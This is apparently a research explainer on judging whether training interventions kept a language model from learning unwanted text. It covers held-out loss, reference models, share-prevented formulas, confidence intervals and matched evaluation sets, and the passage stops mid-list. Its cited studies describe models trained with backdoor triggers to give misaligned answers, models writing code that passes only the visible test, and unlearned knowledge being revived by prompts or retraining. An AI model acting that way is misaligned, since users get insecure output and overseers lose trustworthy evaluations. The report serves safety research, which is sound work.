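# Measuring whether a training intervention prevented learning: held-out loss on adversarial and clean data

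## What the comparison measures and what "prevented learning" can mean

A language model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next in a text, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until these predictions fit a large body of text. The model picks up whatever that text contains, including things its developers would rather it did not learn or imitate. Researchers have therefore devised training methods to keep a model from learning one kind of text while it learns everything else. The usual test compares how badly the trained model predicts unseen text of the unwanted kind with how badly it predicts unseen ordinary text.

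Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran a clear version of this test in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small, 64-million-parameter model on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, and wanted it to learn only the English. Spanish stood in for material such as weapons research, with the advantage that it is easy to tell which stories are in Spanish. Their method steered what the model learned from the Spanish stories into a small reserved part of the network, which they set to zero after training. Even when 1% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, the finished model predicted new Spanish stories almost as badly as a model that had seen no Spanish at all. Its English was slightly worse than that of a model trained on filtered data.

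The model does badly on Spanish, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it never learned any or learned a good deal and lost the ability to show it.

### Loss, perplexity and held-out text

The score in these tests is the cross-entropy loss. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes −ln p, which is zero for a certain prediction and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

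L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Loss computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. Suppose we evaluate two models on the Spanish sentence "El perro duerme" ("The dog sleeps"), where each word is one token.

| Token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln p | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
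| perro | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| duerme | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.000001 | 13.82 |
| Average loss | | 2.00 | | 5.30 |

Some papers give perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Model A has a perplexity of about 7.4, so its uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. Model B has a perplexity of 200. For scale, a model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Models A and B have the same loss on two of the three tokens, and the whole gap between them comes from a single word.

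Held-out text is text that the experimenters set aside before training, so that the model cannot score well by memorising it. In a second experiment, on English Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject, Shilov and colleagues set aside 5,000 articles in each subject category. Researchers hold out two sets, one from the unwanted kind of text and one from the ordinary kind, because neither loss means much by itself. For example, in *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) deleted the part of a 700-million-parameter model in which they had tried to concentrate virology. The loss on held-out text about hazardous biology rose by 1.69 nats, but the loss on ordinary educational web pages rose by 1.94, so the deletion had damaged the model generally. A difference appeared only after they gave the model a little repair training on ordinary text and then briefly tried to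 teach it the virology again. The biology loss was then 0.18 nats above its starting value, and the ordinary loss was 0.03 above.

### Three senses of "adversarial"

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for three different kinds of input, and a high loss means something different on each.

"Adversarial" data most often means documents that a developer does not want the model to learn from, either because they are harmful in themselves or because an attacker has planted them in the training data (poisoning). This report mainly uses that sense. The adversarial distribution is the class of text that such documents come from, and the clean distribution is the text the model should still learn. Papers on removing knowledge use the terms "forget" and "retain" sets for these, and safety papers use "harmful" and "benign" data.

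In a second usage, the input looks ordinary except for a backdoor trigger, a string of characters that switches on some other behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 samples of secure code whose prompts did not. The model gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained the trigger and ordinary ones otherwise. Testing only on held-out data without the trigger would miss all of that learning.

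In work on image classifiers, an adversarial example is an input altered very slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) points out that these examples usually give a higher training loss than clean data. This happens even with ordinary models, so high loss on them is a sign of fragility and doesn't show whether an intervention prevented learning.

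### The interventions under test

The simplest method is data filtering, which removes unwanted text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched training documents for a list of terms connected with biological threats. In some runs they used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents, and they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on what remained. Filters can also work on single tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) either replaced medical tokens with a placeholder or kept them in the input but excluded them from the loss, which is called loss masking.

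Gradient routing keeps the text in the training data but limits which parts of the network it can change. Each training example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would lower the loss on that example. Cloud and colleagues masked these gradients so that chosen examples could change only chosen parts of the network, then deleted those parts. Selective gradient masking, the method in the Spanish experiment, is a variant of gradient routing. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. When a detector flags misbehaviour, the update changes only a removable add-on.

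Inoculation prompting applies to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programs that cheat by passing only the visible test, with prompts that requested such programs. Under normal prompts, the model then cheated less than one fine-tuned without the request. Tan and colleagues suggest this happens because the request makes the trait less surprising to the model, so training has less to change.

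Preventative steering does something similar inside the network. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as replacing the activations h at one layer (the intermediate values computed there) with h + εv. Here v is the average activation on responses that show the trait minus the average on responses that show its opposite, and ε sets the strength. The trainer removes the vector after training. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that the method also changes how models refuse requests, by an amount that depends on the trait.

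Defences against harmful fine-tuning deal with a later stage, when someone trains a safe model on bad data. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts them by whether they act before the harmful training, during it, or afterwards as a repair. TAR, one of the methods that act before the training, is meant to keep the loss on harmful samples high even after an attacker has trained on them, according to *Antibody* (2026). High adversarial loss is therefore both what TAR optimises for and the evidence that it worked, which is a reason to want other evidence too.

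Unlearnable data are made by people who want to stop others from training on their pictures. They add noise too faint to see, and a classifier trained on the result fails on new images. *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (2023) describes one method, which chooses noise that makes the training loss low from the start, so that little seems left to learn. With such data, low training loss therefore goes with poor held-out performance. In an experiment in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), a classifier still performed well when 80% of the images had noise, because it could learn enough from the 20% that were clean. Its good held-out score did not show that it had learned anything from the protected images.

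### Three things a high loss could mean

In the strongest sense, "prevented learning" means that the model never acquired the material. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a model that lacks the internal machinery for a task from one that merely performs poorly at it. Filtering the training data comes closest to ensuring that the machinery is absent, but even filtering can fail. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English training documents that contained only the occasional French phrase. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did lack the biological knowledge in their parameters, but they could still use it when a prompt supplied it.

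In a weaker sense, "prevented learning" can mean that the model learned the material but does not express it in the context of the test. Suppose that every training example begins "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and that the evaluator, using a different prompt, finds the model barely changed. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* points out that the training may have failed to instil the trait, or may have instilled it so that it appears mainly with that prompt. The second does happen, since Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out broadly misaligned answers, although no such prompt had appeared in training. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* notes that prompts resembling the training instruction can also have this effect.

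The third possibility is that the model learned the material and no longer shows it under ordinary prompts, but can recover it with little or no retraining. Methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model often leave it recoverable. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports recovering at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested, when the knowledge came from pretraining (the first, general stage of training) and the removal had left other abilities intact. In the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues, a model treated with one such method needed 50 steps of retraining to return to the biology loss of an untreated model, while a model trained without biology and its neighbouring subjects needed 350. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising keywords in the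 prompt could revive supposedly forgotten knowledge without any retraining, and that methods which resisted this tended to damage the model more broadly.

Which reading matters depends on who will have the model's parameters. The second may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls the prompts. A developer who publishes the parameters needs something close to the first, since anyone can download and retrain the model.

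### Predicting a text and behaving like it

Low adversarial loss also needs careful interpretation. It shows that a model can predict a kind of text, but a model can predict insults well without being inclined to insult anyone. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus a growing share, from 0 to 25%, of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The more 4chan data a model was trained on, the better it recognised toxic language and the more toxic its unprompted output became. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity during generation, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data produced less toxic text than those trained on none.

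Prediction and behaviour are also linked. Experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) artificially activated a "toxic persona" feature in a model that had received no bad training. The model's loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. This suggests that a model can get better at predicting bad advice by becoming one that gives it.

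Loss should track behaviour most closely when it is measured on an assistant's replies to ordinary questions, since it is computed from the probability that the model would write those replies. Averaging over tokens weakens this link. For example, one model might begin a 100-token harmful reply with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.001, while both average 1 nat per token on the rest. Their losses would be 0.99 and 1.06 nats per token. The gap is small even though the first model is 900 times as likely to begin the reply, because the other 99 tokens are scored with the harmful opening already supplied. Wichers and colleagues measured behaviour directly, by sampling replies to held-out prompts and counting how often the model cheated.

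### What can mislead the comparison

Several things can raise the adversarial loss when nothing was prevented, or hide prevention that did occur.

- A loss is high or low only against other models, which is why the share of learning prevented places it between a model trained on everything without the intervention and a model that never saw the adversarial data.
- Held-out text of the unwanted kind contains plenty of ordinary language, and an article on viruses is mostly plain English that any competent model predicts well.
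- A nat on Spanish is not worth the same as a nat on English, and a few near-zero probabilities can inflate an average, as "duerme" did above.
- An intervention may simply have made a worse model, with higher loss on everything.
- Both losses move throughout training, so the verdict can depend on when the experimenters stopped.
- Some interventions act on the very quantity under test: Rathi and Radford caution that loss masking gives cross-entropy a privileged position as a measure, and they added question-answering tests for that reason.
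- Changing the prompt between training and testing can suppress wanted and unwanted traits alike, even when the training prompt had nothing to do with either.
- Slow relearning can come from general damage to the model as well as from missing knowledge.

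## Choosing the models to compare

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on customer-service transcripts, some of which contain abusive replies that the model should not learn to write. The company tries an intervention, then measures a held-out loss of 3.00 nats on abusive transcripts and 2.70 on polite ones. This difference doesn't show that the intervention worked, because abusive replies might be harder for any model to predict if they contain more slang and misspelling.

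The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also affects the two losses. In the bilingual experiment of Shilov and colleagues, the same stories took 466 million tokens in English and 718 million in Spanish, because the tokenizer came from a model trained mostly on English. Each Spanish token covers less of a story, so even a model that knows both languages equally well would not necessarily have the same loss per token in each.

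### The four models

The company can only interpret its two losses by running other models on the same text. It needs four models in all:

- The **starting model** is the model as it was before the training in question.
- The **control model** begins from the starting model and trains on the full mixture of clean and adversarial data, without the intervention.
- The **intervened model** trains on the same mixture with the intervention.
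- The **clean-only reference** trains on the clean data alone.

Here are invented losses for the company's four models, in nats per token.

| Model | Adversarial loss | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.35 | 2.95 |
| Control model | 2.40 | 2.52 |
| Intervened model | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Clean-only reference | 3.20 | 2.50 |

Each pair of models answers a different question, as long as the two differ only in the way described.

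| Difference | Adversarial | Clean | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting − control | 0.95 | 0.43 | Everything that ordinary training teaches |
| Starting − reference | 0.15 | 0.45 | What the clean data teach |
| Starting − intervened | 0.35 | 0.25 | What the model learned despite the intervention |
| Reference − control | 0.80 | −0.02 | What the adversarial data add |
| Intervened − control | 0.60 | 0.18 | The effect of the intervention |
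| Reference − intervened | 0.20 | −0.20 | How far the intervened model is from one that never saw the adversarial data |

The control improved by 0.95 nats on abusive transcripts. Training on the polite transcripts alone would have produced 0.15 of this improvement, because they contain the same products, complaints and greetings. Only the other 0.80 counts as learning that the intervention could have prevented.

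Using the starting model in place of the reference would save a training run but misstate how much learning the intervention prevented. The company would conclude that it had prevented 0.60 of 0.95 nats, or 63% of the learning, when the right comparison is 0.60 of 0.80, or 75%. The error is much larger in pretraining, where the starting model has random parameters and a loss of around 10.8 nats on everything, so the same intervention would seem to have prevented only 7%.

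The reference model is usually the hardest to obtain. Cloud and colleagues call retraining from scratch on clean data a gold standard for removing knowledge, but it takes a full training run and requires accurate labels. When a method produces several versions of a model, each may need its own reference. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a method that puts each sensitive subject in a removable module. They first tested it on children's stories with 48 topics, four of which had modules. To judge five configurations of one model, they trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the 44 core topics and four on the core topics plus one further topic.

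Filtering also depends on good labels. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data, the filter let unlabelled sensitive text through, and their own method removed more of the unwanted capability than filtering did. A model filtered this way is a competing method. It can't show how a model that never learned the material would behave, because it learned some of it.

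### The share of learning prevented

The three trained models give a single number for how much of the learning the intervention prevented:

share prevented = [L_adv(intervened) − L_adv(control)] / [L_adv(reference) − L_adv(control)]

where L_adv is the loss on held-out adversarial text. With the invented numbers,

share prevented = (3.00 − 2.40) / (3.20 − 2.40) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

A share of 0 means the intervened model predicts abusive transcripts as well as the control does, and a share of 1 means it predicts them as badly as a model that never saw any. The 0.75 is a proportion of the difference in loss between those two models, measured in nats, not the proportion of insults that the intervened model failed to learn.

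The formula also leaves out the clean losses, which readers need to interpret its result. The intervened model's clean loss is 0.18 above the control's, so the intervention made the model worse at polite transcripts too. This general damage probably caused some of the 0.60 rise on abusive transcripts, but the formula counts the whole rise as prevented learning.

If the intervened model had an adversarial loss of 2.32, the share would be **below 0**, at −0.10, and the model would have learned the abusive transcripts better than without the intervention. A small negative share can also be noise. An intervention that does nothing has a true share of 0, so about half its measurements should come out negative.

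The share is above 1 when the intervened model has a higher loss on the adversarial text than a model that never saw it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) produced this result on purpose in *DETER*. They pretrained models on web text from which they had filtered medical documents, and after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions. At about one billion parameters, the filtered model's loss was 1.27 above that of an unfiltered control, and the suppressed model's was 4.09 above it. Taking the filtered model as the reference gives a share of 4.09/1.27, or 3.2.

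That means the model is actively bad at giving medical answers, not that the method prevented learning three times over, and the effect may or may not be hard to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a topic, to their filtered model. RMU's share was even higher, at 3.7, but its effect took far less retraining to undo. Shares above 1 can also come from general damage, from a few tokens with near-zero probabilities, or from a reference model that learned some of the material because its filter missed documents.

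**A control that barely learned.** The share is unreliable when the control and the reference have nearly the same adversarial loss, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In the invented example, their losses differ by 0.80, so an error of 0.01 in the intervened model's loss changes the share by about 0.01. If the control's loss were 3.18, only 0.02 below the reference's, the same error would change the share by 0.5.

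Errors in the other two losses matter as well. If D is the gap between reference and control, s is the share, and the three losses have independent standard errors σ_I, σ_C and σ_R (for intervened, control and reference), then the standard error of the share is approximately

SE(s) ≈ (1/D) · √[σ_I² + (1 − s)²σ_C² + s²σ_R²]

If each loss has a standard error of 0.01, this gives a standard error of 0.016 for the share in the original example. With a gap of 0.02 and a share of 0.5, the standard error is 0.61, so the measurement is compatible with both complete success and complete failure.

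The comparison works only if the control learns the adversarial class. Rathi and Radford first tried medical question-answering tests on their smaller models, but the unfiltered baselines were too weak to show whether filtering had helped, so they used those tests only on their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters. They also chose a training corpus rich in educational text, because even models of that size did poorly on the tests when trained on ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models to 50% accuracy on a four-option test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments.

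If the gap is still small, it is better to give the three losses and leave out the ratio.

### The running example: selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues trained most of the models this design requires. They used a transformer, which is a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a layer of hidden units that processes the result. In every block of the Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology.

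They then divided the training data into examples labelled adversarial, examples labelled clean, and unlabelled examples. Only 10% of the clean data received a label. The rest went into the unlabelled group, together with any adversarial text that the labelling had missed. Training treats each group differently:

1. On an example labelled adversarial, the whole network makes the predictions, and the trainer computes a gradient for every parameter. The trainer then sets the gradients outside the reserved part to zero, so the example changes only the reserved part.
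2. On an example labelled clean, the trainer sets the reserved part to zero while the network makes its predictions. The remaining parameters learn to do without it.
3. On an unlabelled example, the trainer masks nothing, and any parameter can change.
4. After training, the trainer sets the reserved part to zero for good.

The earlier version of gradient routing by Cloud and colleagues stops the gradient at the activations of chosen layers. This also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, which disrupts training. Selective gradient masking lets the full gradient pass through the network and discards only the updates to parameters that should not change.

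The weak point is step 3, where an unlabelled Spanish story could teach Spanish to the part of the network that stays. Shilov and colleagues expected such stories to affect mainly the reserved part, because it would already specialise in Spanish by then. To check this, they measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the parameters. In the reserved part, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English ones, but in the rest of the network the gradients were similar in size, with English slightly ahead. The researchers acknowledge that gradient size therefore can't fully explain why the part that stays learns so little Spanish, and suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

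Their two experiments fit the four-model design as follows. Both are pretraining experiments, so the starting model is random.

| Role | Spanish stories, 64M parameters | Wikipedia biology, 254M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No filter | No filter |
| Intervened model | Selective gradient masking with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled | Selective gradient masking with Wikipedia's topic labels |
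| Clean-only reference | Perfect filter | Weak filter or strict filter, both approximate |
| Competing method | Filter that misses 1% of the Spanish | The same two filters |

In the Spanish experiment, the researchers knew the language of every story, so they could train a reference model on perfectly filtered data. They also trained a model on data from a filter that missed 1% of the Spanish, the same error rate their own method had to handle. Comparing the intervened model with the perfect filter shows how much Spanish it still learned, and comparing it with the imperfect filter shows whether a developer with those labels should prefer masking or filtering. Shilov and colleagues did not expect to beat the perfect filter, since they wanted a model that behaves as if it had never seen Spanish. A share well above 1 would have suggested that something else was wrong.

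No filter perfectly separates biology from the rest of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classification service scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Articles labeled biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The weak filter removed only those articles, but an article on medicine or rivers may also contain plenty of biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The model trained on the strictly filtered data came closer to having seen no biology, but it also missed text it was supposed to learn.

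The share is worth computing against both filters. The model trained with selective gradient masking had a higher biology loss than either filtered model, so its share is above 1 with either as the reference. Shilov and colleagues think it learned less than the weakly filtered model from the biology scattered through other articles. In support of this, its loss on neighbouring subjects lay between those of the two filtered models, so it had kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. But its general loss was slightly above the control's, so general damage could account for part of the result. Shilov and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military and warfare articles in place of biology.

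### What to hold equal

Comparing two models isolates the effect of the intervention only if everything else about their training is the same. The models should have the same architecture, initial parameters, clean data, batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each update. Shilov and colleagues, like many others, raised it briefly at the start and then lowered it gradually along a cosine curve. Models usually improve noticeably as the rate comes down, so stopping a long run halfway does not give the same model as a run planned to be half as long. A reference model trained for fewer steps needs its own schedule that ends when its training does.

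Filtering makes it impossible to hold all of this equal. After removing the adversarial text, the experimenter can stop training early, so that the reference sees the same clean text as the control but trains for fewer steps. Or the experimenter can replace the removed text with more clean text, so that the reference trains for the same number of steps but sees more clean text than the control.

Shilov and colleagues did it both ways. In the Spanish experiment, each model trained for one pass through its data. Spanish accounted for 61% of the tokens, so the perfectly filtered model trained on well under half as many tokens as the control. In the Wikipedia experiment, all models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained more on other subjects. Both filtered models finished with a lower general loss than the unfiltered control. The company's example shows the same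 effect in clean loss, which is 2.50 for the reference and 2.52 for the control.

The effect of the extra training is small compared with a typical adversarial gap, but it can be as large as the increase in clean loss that an intervention causes. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of their training tokens and kept the number of steps the same. At all four model sizes, the filtered model's loss on ordinary web text was 0.02 to 0.03 nats below the unfiltered control's. At the largest size, their suppression method appears to raise this loss by 0.01 nats compared with the control, but the increase is 0.03 nats compared with the filtered model, which trained on the same filtered corpus.

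O'Brien and colleagues also found that removing text about biological threats lowers the amount of science in the training data. Their filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass through the remaining documents to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the baseline. For the final 50 billion tokens, which came from higher-quality text, the researchers replaced the documents removed by their weaker filter with others that contained suspicious terms but had been judged safe by a classifier. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, but text so close to the subject may teach the model some of what the filter was meant to remove.

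Whether to hold the clean data or the training steps equal depends on the question. A comparison meant to show what the adversarial text taught the model should hold the clean data equal, even if the reference then trains for less time. A developer with a fixed computing budget who wants to know which method gives the better model should hold the steps equal. If adversarial text makes up 3.7% of the tokens, the two choices will give similar answers. At 61% they may not, and training both references is worthwhile if the models are small.

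The models should also be treated alike after training. If the intervened model gets repair training on clean text, as in the virology experiment of Cloud and colleagues, a control without the same repair is at a disadvantage. Shilov and colleagues adjusted the outputs of all their models, including the filtered ones, in the same way before measuring the loss.

### Seeds and intervals

Two runs of the same experiment with different random seeds give slightly different losses, because the seed determines the initial parameters and usually the order of the training data. Measuring this variation requires training with several seeds. The control, intervened and reference models should share a seed within each repetition, so that some of the variation cancels out when their losses are compared.

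Suppose three seeds give shares of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the standard error is 0.05/√3, or 0.029. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.63 to 0.87. Three seeds are enough to show that this intervention had an effect, but not to distinguish it from one with a share of 0.80.

Pretraining takes a lot of compute, so few researchers repeat it often. Cloud and colleagues did 20 runs, but of a tiny network that encodes images of digits. Shilov and colleagues averaged their Wikipedia losses over three runs. It is important to check which stage of training was repeated. Glarou and Jaggi used three seeds for the fine-tuning they did after pretraining, so their error bars leave out any variation between pretraining runs.

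A second source of noise is the choice of held-out documents. Some documents are much harder to predict than others, and this variation can hide the effect of the intervention unless you compare the models document by document. Here is an invented example with four abusive transcripts of equal length.

| Document | Control | Intervened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 2.15 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.75 | 0.65 |
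| 3 | 2.60 | 3.15 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 3.95 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 2.40 | 3.00 | 0.60 |

The intervened model does worse on every document, and by almost the same amount. The average difference is 0.60, with a standard error of only 0.03 (the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by √4). If we treated the two columns of losses as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 0.52, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

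The calculation should count documents, not tokens, because tokens from the same document are not independent. If a model hasn't learned the name of a virus, it may predict the name badly every time it comes up. If each document has m tokens and the losses of any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent tokens. With 400 tokens per document and a correlation of just 0.02, that factor is about 9, so an interval that treats every token as independent would be about a third as wide as it should be.

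The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval for the share itself. From a test set of 5,000 documents, one draws 5,000 at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes all three models' losses and the share on that sample. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the shares form the interval. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of documents. If each model was trained only once, even a very large test set can't show how much the share would vary between training runs.

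## Building the adversarial and clean held-out sets

Every loss in the company's tables is an average over a chosen set of transcripts. The abusive transcripts will differ from the polite ones in other ways besides abuse. They may be longer, come from a different call centre, or date from a month when a product kept breaking. Any of these differences can change the loss even if the intervention did nothing.

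### Which differences cancel

Many of these differences are harmless because the company scores the same transcripts with every model, and the share of learning prevented uses only differences between the models' losses. Anything that makes a text equally harder for every model leaves the share unchanged, as would happen if misspellings added 0.3 nats to each model's abusive loss.

Features of the data that affect some models' losses more than others' can distort the comparison. Suppose all the abusive transcripts date from 2025 and all the polite ones from 2023. The control learns the names of the 2025 products from the abusive transcripts, but the clean-only reference never sees them. Part of the 0.80-nat gap between these two models then comes from knowledge of product names. An intervention that kept the model from learning the names but not the insults could still get credit for a sizeable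 share of the gap.

An intervention can also damage the model in a way that raises loss more on one set than on the other. For example, if it makes the model worse at using distant context, loss will rise more on long transcripts than on short ones. If the abusive transcripts are longer than the clean ones, this damage looks like prevented learning.

| Difference between the sets | What cancels between models | What can remain |
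|---|---|---|
| Topic | Some subjects are harder to predict | The adversarial data teach harmless facts about the subject too |
| Length | Tokens early in a text have little context | Damage to the use of long context |
| Format | Dialogue, code and tables differ in difficulty | Only the adversarial training data have the format |
| Language | Languages differ in difficulty and in how the tokenizer splits them | Damage that is worse in one language |
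| Date | Recent text is full of unfamiliar names | Only the adversarial training data contain the names |
| Source | Some publications are more formulaic | Only the adversarial training data show the house style |
| Intrinsic predictability | Slang and misspellings raise every model's loss | Damage that falls mainly on rare words |

Ordinary text inside the adversarial documents can also distort the share. Suppose a supervisor takes over halfway through each abusive transcript, and the second half is polite. Assume each model predicts this polite text as well as it predicts the polite transcripts.

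| Model | Abusive half | Polite half | Whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.40 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
| Intervened | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.85 |
| Clean-only reference | 3.20 | 2.50 | 2.85 |

The share is 0.75 on the abusive halves but 1.00 on the whole transcripts. Including the polite halves shrinks the gap between control and reference, and it adds loss caused by general damage to the intervened model. If the intervened model had matched the control on polite text, the share on whole transcripts would have been 0.77. The company can avoid most of this error by giving each model the whole transcript as context but averaging the loss over only the abusive turns.

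### What went wrong in membership inference

Researchers who study membership inference have the most experience with mismatched sets. They try to tell, usually from a model's loss, whether a given text was in the model's training data. To test a method, they need texts from the training data ("members") and texts from outside it ("non-members"). They often report the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

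Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five membership inference attacks on models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). When members came from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, most results were close to guessing. On Wikipedia articles, the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model gave an AUC of 0.516. They then replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles written after August 2023, more than three years later than the members. With the same model, the AUC rose to 0.680.

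Another of the five methods subtracts a second model's loss on the same text to correct for how hard the text is. Its AUC rose even further, from 0.579 to 0.796. The second model came from a different family, so the newer articles probably weren't equally unfamiliar to both models. Subtraction removes a difference in difficulty only when the text is equally familiar to both models, so the control and the reference should share their clean training data.

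Two groups then showed that one could get high scores on the popular test sets without any language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight of these sets and found that methods that did not use the model beat the best published result on all of them. On WikiMIA, which also compares older and newer Wikipedia articles, the best published method found 43.2% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. At the same rate of false flags, a simple classifier that counted words found 94.7%, and checking the dates mentioned in each text found 52.3%.

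*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) used a similar word-count classifier and examined which words distinguished the sets. On WikiMIA, they were mostly years. In one collection of old books, members and non-members had similar publication dates, from 1850 to 1910, but the classifier still separated them almost perfectly. It had detected changes over time in the wording of the notices that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, adds to its books. After the researchers cut the first and last 10% of every book, the AUC was still 0.889. Books that went online later contained fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs.

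*FiMMIA* (2025) reports the same problem in newer work, with severe mismatches in most of the recent text and image test sets it examined. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by dividing the Pythia models' training text at a given training step. The models were trained on the text in shuffled order, so the text before and after that step were random samples of the same collection. Four classifiers that used only the text had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. None of the six membership methods did significantly better than chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

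A mismatch can also hide a real effect. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared sets matched for wording and length, and where possible for quality and date, with unmatched sets from the same sources. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of a perplexity-based method by 0.29. Another method divides the loss by the size of the compressed text to correct for the text's complexity. This correction reversed the error, so the mismatch lowered that method's AUC by 0.31.

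Averaging over many documents does not remove a bias that they all share. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models if one pools evidence from many documents. Held-out loss also pools evidence, so it can reveal effects that are invisible in a single document. But pooling also makes a small shared bias easier to detect, and that bias is easy to mistake for a precise result.

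### Matched pairs, separation checks and a third set

The adversarial and clean sets differ by design, but they should differ only in the adversarial element. In membership inference, by contrast, the member and non-member sets should be impossible to tell apart without the model.

Matched pairs come closest to this. Suppose the company writes two versions of a reply that begins "Your refund will take five days", one ending with thanks and the other with an insult. A model gives identical probabilities to both versions until they diverge, so only the endings need scoring. Here are invented losses for the endings, in nats per token.

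| Model | Polite ending | Abusive ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Intervened | 1.80 | 6.00 | 4.20 |
| Clean-only reference | 1.50 | 6.90 | 5.40 |

The abusive endings alone give a share of 3.00/3.90, or 0.77. The differences give 2.70/3.90, or 0.69, because the subtraction removes the 0.30 nats by which the intervened model also got worse at polite endings. This correction is right only if the damage raises both losses equally.

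For a backdoor like the one Tan and colleagues trained, the pair would be the same coding request with and without the trigger, each followed by the same insecure program. The request without the trigger should contain a meaningless string of similar length, because any odd string may change the loss on what follows. Duan and colleagues found that even tiny edits can raise the loss. They replaced one token in each of a set of training texts with a random one. At a loss threshold where 10% of real non-members were misclassified as members, none of the altered texts were classified as members. An insult clumsily inserted into a polite reply could raise the loss in the same way.

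Shilov and colleagues made their Spanish stories by translating the English ones with a language model, so the two sets share characters and plots and are close to matched pairs. Both versions in a pair like this must go into the same split, either training or test. Otherwise a model could learn a plot in English and find the Spanish version easier to predict without having learned any more Spanish.

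Many adversarial documents have no natural clean counterpart. For example, a paper on making a virus more infectious can't be made harmless while keeping the rest the same. The alternative is to pick matching documents from a large pool of clean text. Shi and colleagues did this for their membership test, using an automated search for a subset with the same number of documents as the other set, a total length within 250 tokens of that set's, and word frequencies and dates as similar as possible.

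One can then check the result with a classifier that never sees the language model:

1. Remove or mask the adversarial element, for example by deleting the insults from the abusive transcripts.
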